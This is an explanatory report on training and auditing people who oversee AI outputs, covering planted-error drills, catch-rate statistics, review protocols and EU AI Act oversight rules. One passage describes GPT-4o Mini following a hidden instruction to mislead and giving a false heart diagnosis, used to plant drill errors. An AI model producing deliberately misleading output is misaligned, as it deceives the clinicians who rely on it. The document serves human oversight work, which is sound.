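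The trainer should also interrupt some checks halfway, with a phone call or an urgent question, and see whether the trainee returns to the unopened evidence. Interruptions alone may teach nothing, so trainees need a method for handling them, such as noting their place before they answer. A message at the end of an interruption worked well in the experiment by Dodhia and Dismukes, and a review tool could similarly list the unread evidence when the reviewer comes back.

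Trainers should score how trainees check the work as well as what they decide. If 18 of 20 summaries are sound, a trainee who approves everything without reading gets 90 percent of the decisions right. Counting clicks is no better, because trainees can open the right readings and take nothing in, as the Berlin students did. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found similar behaviour among 36 people who did programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong with no visible sign of the error. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. They ran generic checks, failed to produce evidence that could have exposed the defect, or misread the evidence they had. A trainer could therefore ask what the trainee looked at, whether it could have revealed the error, and what it showed.

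Trainees also need to know why a step exists. The operators at Three Mile Island had learned a rule about the pressurizer without learning when it stopped applying. A code reviewer who understands that tests cover only the cases somebody thought of can judge when passing them is enough.

The last rule is to practise with wrong diagnoses as well as missed alarms, because practice with one did not protect the Berlin students against the other. In an AI-written patient summary, a false statement is like a wrong diagnosis, and an omitted allergy is like a missed alarm. A trainee who compares each sentence with the record will find the false statement but may not notice the omitted allergy, because no sentence mentions it. Finding omissions takes a different routine, such as reading the AI's version only after listing the few facts that any summary must contain.

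| Rule | Main evidence | Tested on people overseeing AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the fault and its timing | Airline pilots in a simulator | No |
| Practise with interruptions | Memory experiments and pilots' reports | No |
| Score the check as well as the decision | Students using a simple diagnostic aid | Partly: *Looks Fine to Me* observed the problem but did not test this remedy |
| Teach why a step exists | FAA guidance and accident investigations | Partly: French pupils who learned how chatbots fail accepted fewer poor suggestions |
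| Include wrong diagnoses and missed alarms | Students using a simple diagnostic aid | No |

### How a planted-error drill works

A planted-error drill tests whether people catch errors deliberately placed in the material they check. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a drill for AI advice. Its main example is a doctor who uses an AI assistant to draft replies to patients' emails and may be too busy to read every draft.

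The organisation first chooses which errors to plant. They should not be obvious, but they must make the draft worse than what the doctor would have written alone. For patients' emails, any mistake that could harm someone's health qualifies. Where speed also matters, managers must decide how large an error has to be to outweigh the time saved. If they cannot set that threshold in advance, Hunter and colleagues suggest planting errors of several sizes. Missing a glaring error is then much stronger evidence of over-reliance than missing a subtle one.

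Staff can insert errors by hand or give the model a hidden instruction to mislead. In one demonstration, GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, followed such an instruction and attributed a heart sound to a narrowed valve. Without the instruction, it typically gave the correct answer, a hole between the heart's upper chambers. Automatic insertion takes less work, but a person should still inspect each error, because scoring a drill requires knowing what was wrong.

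Unannounced drills during ordinary work give the most realistic results but carry the most risk. Hunter and colleagues suggest planting an error in perhaps one email in 1,000. A manager could secretly time the drills to avoid emergencies, and some doctors could be allowed to suspend them. Where a false output is never acceptable, as in nuclear command, drills belong in a separate training environment.

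In the email drill, a doctor passes by reporting the error and fails by trying to send the email. This scoring also gives credit to a doctor who rejects the flawed email for the wrong reason. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgment in science, has a stricter procedure, in which people locate a known error by quoting the evidence and recalculating the figures. The drill could instead give credit only to doctors who point to the false sentence.

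The email system withdraws the error by blocking sending for the length of the drill and telling the doctor at once about a miss. Investigators then check that no harm followed and discuss the result with the doctor. A doctor who repeatedly misses errors gets a warning and then a course. If many people miss errors, the organisation may need to redesign the decision or, in an extreme case, stop using the AI. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and would respond to a miss with a break, a change of task or retraining. *Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists a related method called "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to test whether its reviewers contribute anything.

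Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone. If a doctor misses an AI's error, that does not prove over-reliance, because the doctor may not have known the answer anyway. To tell the difference, an organisation also needs to know how the doctor handles similar questions without AI.

The proposal includes a trial design but no results. About 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 questions in an hour. One group would work without AI, another with it, and a third with AI plus one or two planted errors followed by feedback. This would show whether a drill changes behaviour within the hour, but not whether the change lasts. Hunter and colleagues model the drill on fake phishing emails, which is not encouraging because the lessons in the large phishing studies achieved little. Even if drills don't improve checking,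 they could still be used to measure it.

### What a score can show

Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is p = 14/20 = 0.70. With n = 20 errors, and z = 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, Wilson's formula for a proportion gives

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

= (0.796 ± 0.223) ÷ 1.192 ≈ 0.48 to 0.85.

The reviewer may catch anywhere from about half to about six in seven of such errors. If the same person caught 17 of 20 after a course, the improvement could easily be due to chance. Narrowing the range to about five percentage points either side of the score would take roughly 320 planted errors. The score also depends on how hard the errors are, so a manager can compare two reviewers only if both faced errors of similar difficulty.

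Hunter and colleagues would flag anyone who fails to report an error. That is too strict for a drill of 20. A reviewer who catches 95 percent of errors would still miss at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64,

so the rule would flag nearly two-thirds of very careful reviewers.

If one in every 1,000 AI-drafted emails contains a planted error, a doctor who sends 40 of these emails a day would need 500 working days to encounter 20 planted errors. Fifty such doctors would together encounter 20 in ten days. A hospital can therefore use a drill at that rate to measure how well a department checks, but it would learn very little about any one doctor.

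### Objections to planting errors

A drill in which one item in five is wrong prepares people for an error rate they will rarely meet at work. Suppose the reviewer who caught 14 of 20 errors also saw 80 sound items and wrongly rejected 8 of them. In the drill, 14 of the reviewer's 22 rejections were right. At work, if one item in 100 contains an error, the same reviewer would catch 70 of the 100 errors in 10,000 items and reject 990 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only about one rejection in 15 would be right. A reviewer whose rejections are usually wrong may well start to reject fewer items, even though their skill has not changed.

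Trainers could plant errors frequently at first, gradually space them out, and keep planting a few at work after the course ends. This is a guess based on memory research, in which lengthening the gaps between attempts improved later recall. The Berlin experiments lasted only hours, so they cannot show how often a reviewer needs a reminder.

Planted errors can also outnumber real ones. If one item in 10,000 contains a real error and one in 1,000 contains a planted one, about ten of every 11 errors will be drills. Reviewers might then assume that every error is a drill and fail to warn colleagues about a real fault that affects other patients. The employer should have reviewers treat each error as real until somebody tells them otherwise.

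Reviewers may learn to recognize drills rather than find errors, for example because planted errors have a different style or always come on quiet days. An auditor can test for this by thoroughly rechecking a sample of ordinary items. If reviewers catch 90 percent of planted errors but only half of the real ones, either they can tell when they are being tested or the planted errors are too easy. Planting copies of errors that the AI has made before would help with both problems.

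Trust in automation can also fall too far. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two US weapon systems run under different policies. The Army's procedures for the Patriot missile system favoured the machine, and operators followed wrong directions from it. The Navy's procedures for its AEGIS system favoured human judgment, and a bias against the automation caused harm. Drills should therefore count wrongly rejected items as well as missed errors. Some evidence from Berlin is reassuring, since students kept checking even as their trust in the aid recovered after an early failure. But Hunter and colleagues warn that staff may become anxious if they expect a trick at any moment, or may switch to AI tools that their employer does not monitor.

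Finally, a planted error can escape into real work. If a company plants 1,000 errors, reviewers miss 30 percent of them and the block fails once in 1,000 times, then on average

1,000 × 0.30 × 0.001 = 0.3

errors will get through. Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm one error could do and on how many real errors the drill prevents, which nobody has yet measured. If the company trains later models on reviewers' approvals, it also has to delete the planted errors they approved from the training data.

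### Rules for everyday review

Training does little good if the job leaves no time to check. Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of safeguards for people who oversee AI agents but do not test them.

Reviewers should record something they could only have learned by looking at the evidence, such as the dose in the patient's original record. "Checked" or "tests passed" is too vague, just as a vague answer weakens a cockpit checklist. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Reviewers can start writing these entries out of habit too, so an auditor has to compare some of them with the evidence.

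Where feasible, reviewers should judge before they see the AI's answer. This has some direct support, because physicians deferred more to an AI when its suggestion came first. Judging first also creates a record of how often the AI changes a reviewer's mind. A developer cannot write a whole program to review one, but can write down what a change should do and which files it should touch before reading the agent's summary. Reviewers may resist this. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce over-reliance.

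Mandatory checks should be few. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or rereading borderline cases. Some focused on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is less likely to protect students. Employers should therefore decide which checks could prevent serious harm, and use software to check properties that need no judgment.

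The time these checks take sets a limit on workload. If a careful review takes six minutes, a reviewer can do at most 30 in three hours, however long the queue is. Mitchell and colleagues also want enforced breaks, an end to volume targets, and reviewers who do not benefit from approving the work.

Reviewers should rotate between tasks, including some they do without AI. Working unaided maintains the skill they need to recognise errors and shows what they can do alone. A drawback of rotation is that newcomers know less about the project.

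Someone other than the reviewer should audit long runs of approval. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who correct single outputs as they appear from people who look for patterns across many. A run of approvals is one such pattern, but whether it suggests carelessness depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 10 percent of items deserve rejection, a reviewer who rejects exactly those has only a 0.5 percent chance of approving 50 in a row (0.9<sup>50</sup>). If 1 percent deserve it, the chance is about 61 percent. The auditor should therefore treat a long run as a reason to recheck some of the items, not as proof of carelessness.

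This record-keeping is a form of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the data to judge performance, and that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. For example, a reviewer who knows that managers count minutes per item can leave the window open without reviewing the item.

### A recruitment protocol before and after revision

The ICO describes an employer whose software scores job candidates as red, amber or green. The recruiting manager can see each candidate's score and answers and was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on green candidates and only glances at red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions.

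Giving candidates marked red only a glance is an unsafe shortcut. It gives the right result whenever the score is right, but the manager cannot tell from the colour when the score is wrong. The manager also never learns how a rejected candidate would have done in the job.

Some invented figures illustrate the problem. The employer receives 120 applications a day, each takes six minutes to read properly, and the manager has three hours. Reading them all would take 12 hours, so the manager could never have followed the instruction to review all the scores.

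| Part of the protocol | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Score and answers appear together | The reviewer reads the answers and records a provisional decision, then sees the score |
| Required checks | "Review all scores" | Compare the answers with three essential requirements of the job |
| Record | Accept or reject | The passage that decided the matter, and the reason for any change of mind |
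| Workload | One manager, 120 applications | Four reviewers, 30 applications each |
| Rotation | None | Each reviewer spends one day a week on applications without scores |
| Audit | None | A colleague rereads 20 rejections a week, and more after a long run of agreement with the score |
| Drill | None | Two fictional applications a day carry a wrong score |

Because the planted applications are fictional, no real candidate can lose a job through the drill. Each reviewer would see one every two days on average, or 20 in about eight weeks. The provisional decision also shows how the reviewer judged the application without the software, which a drill would not otherwise reveal. A reviewer who first accepts a suitable candidate, then switches to rejection after seeing a false red score, has followed the software against their own better judgment. A reviewer who rejected the same candidate before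 seeing the score has a different problem, which a course on automation bias would not fix.

The revised protocol takes 12 hours of work a day instead of three, which removes most of the time the software was supposed to save. The employer could reduce the hours by reading only a sample of applications, but the software would then decide the rest without human review. That may be defensible if the employer discloses it and meets the legal rules for automated decisions.

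### What EU law requires

Three provisions of the EU's AI Act bear on the training of overseers. Amendments in 2026 changed the wording of one and the start dates of the other two.

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act once required providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them, to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, they must instead "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI for them. These measures should take account of people's knowledge and training and of how they will use the system, but the regulation explicitly does not require anyone to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". This is weaker than the qualification standards for users' understanding that Kahn and colleagues recommended in their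 2024 comparison of weapon systems and other cases.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended, providers must design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

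The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act does not specify how much training is necessary.

The 2026 amendments postponed these parts of Articles 14 and 26 without changing them. Both articles now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged recruitment tool that was on the market before December 2027 without having to train its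 overseers under Article 26.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds the awareness requirement hard to enforce. It also argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness is in any case a modest goal, since students in Skitka's experiment who had learned about automation errors still followed many wrong directions.

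Regulators have not yet settled how to test compliance. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two approaches. An inspector could use a checklist, with items such as whether overseers are adequately trained, know they tend to overtrust AI and have a stop button. Or the inspector could watch overseers work for a set time and record whether they detect bad outputs and correctly override them, which is similar to a planted-error drill. The recruiting manager in the ICO's example might well pass the checklist, because the training had covered reviewing every score.
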